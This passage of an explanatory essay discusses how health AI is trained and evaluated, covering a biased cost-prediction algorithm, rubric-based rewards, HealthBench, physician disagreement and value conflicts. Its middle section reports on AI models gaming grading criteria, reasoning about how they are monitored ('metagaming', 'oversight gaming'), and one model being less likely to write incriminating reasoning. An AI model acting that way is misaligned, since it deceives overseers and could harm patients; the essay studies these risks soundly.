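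The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spent an average of about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where the hospital enrolled people automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and his colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those enrolled automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the developer on a new version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

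In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule requiring hospitals to look for decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The hospital algorithm didn't use race at all. It was flawed because its developers had given it the wrong target, and checking its inputs wouldn't have revealed that.

Language models are less likely to confuse health with cost, because they have read countless texts in which the two differ. But developers still have to train them toward something measurable, such as criteria written by doctors. In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues rewarded a model during training for meeting lists of criteria, and its HealthBench score rose. Doctors' criteria are much closer to health than cost is, but they cover only what the doctors thought of, and a model trained on them for long enough may find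 other ways to meet them. It might learn to recommend an ambulance for every headache because the criteria deduct points for missed emergencies. HealthBench Professional already corrects for one simple trick, writing a longer answer that mentions everything.

A model might also work out how its answers will be graded. OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored and not only about its task, and "oversight gaming" when the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI measures metagaming only when it appears in a model's written reasoning, and it found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Astra did receive about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding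 tasks. But results on coding tasks are weak evidence about medicine, and a health score that keeps rising under heavy training can't by itself show whether patients would be better off.

### Unfamiliar cases and disputed values

Nearly everything in these tests resembles something in the models' training data. Delphi-2M predicts diagnoses that many people have already had, and many of the stories in *BACH-V* came from another language model. The man whose devices replace his heart, kidneys and pancreas is a harder case, because the usual signs of health conflict. Researchers could describe treatments like his, including some that don't exist yet, and ask patients which ones would leave them healthy. They could then see whether a model could predict each patient's answers after talking with that patient about other things. This would test the translation claim more directly than a HealthBench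 score, because doctors wouldn't have worked out in advance what a good answer requires.

The model would also have to cope with disagreement, which is common even among experts. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors about whether an answer met a criterion. The doctors split in 22.5% of cases. The identity of the doctor accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so differences in strictness explain little of the disagreement. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when a conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

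Better-written test questions might therefore remove some of the disagreement. The doctors also disagreed slightly more on criteria that called for a value judgement, but this explained only about 1% of the pattern of disagreement. However, they were grading answers, not deciding how to live. A doctor and a patient can agree on every fact about a heart pump and still disagree about whether life with one is worth having.

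*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives an example of two people who disagree even though they hold the same value. One defends a polluting factory because its jobs help the community, and the other opposes it because its pollution harms the community. An AI could recognize that both care about the community, and predict exactly how many jobs and how much illness the factory would bring, and still not be able to tell from that value whether to close it. The most useful answer might be to set out the trade-off and ask the people who live there. A test with one correct answer per question would give no credit for that answer.
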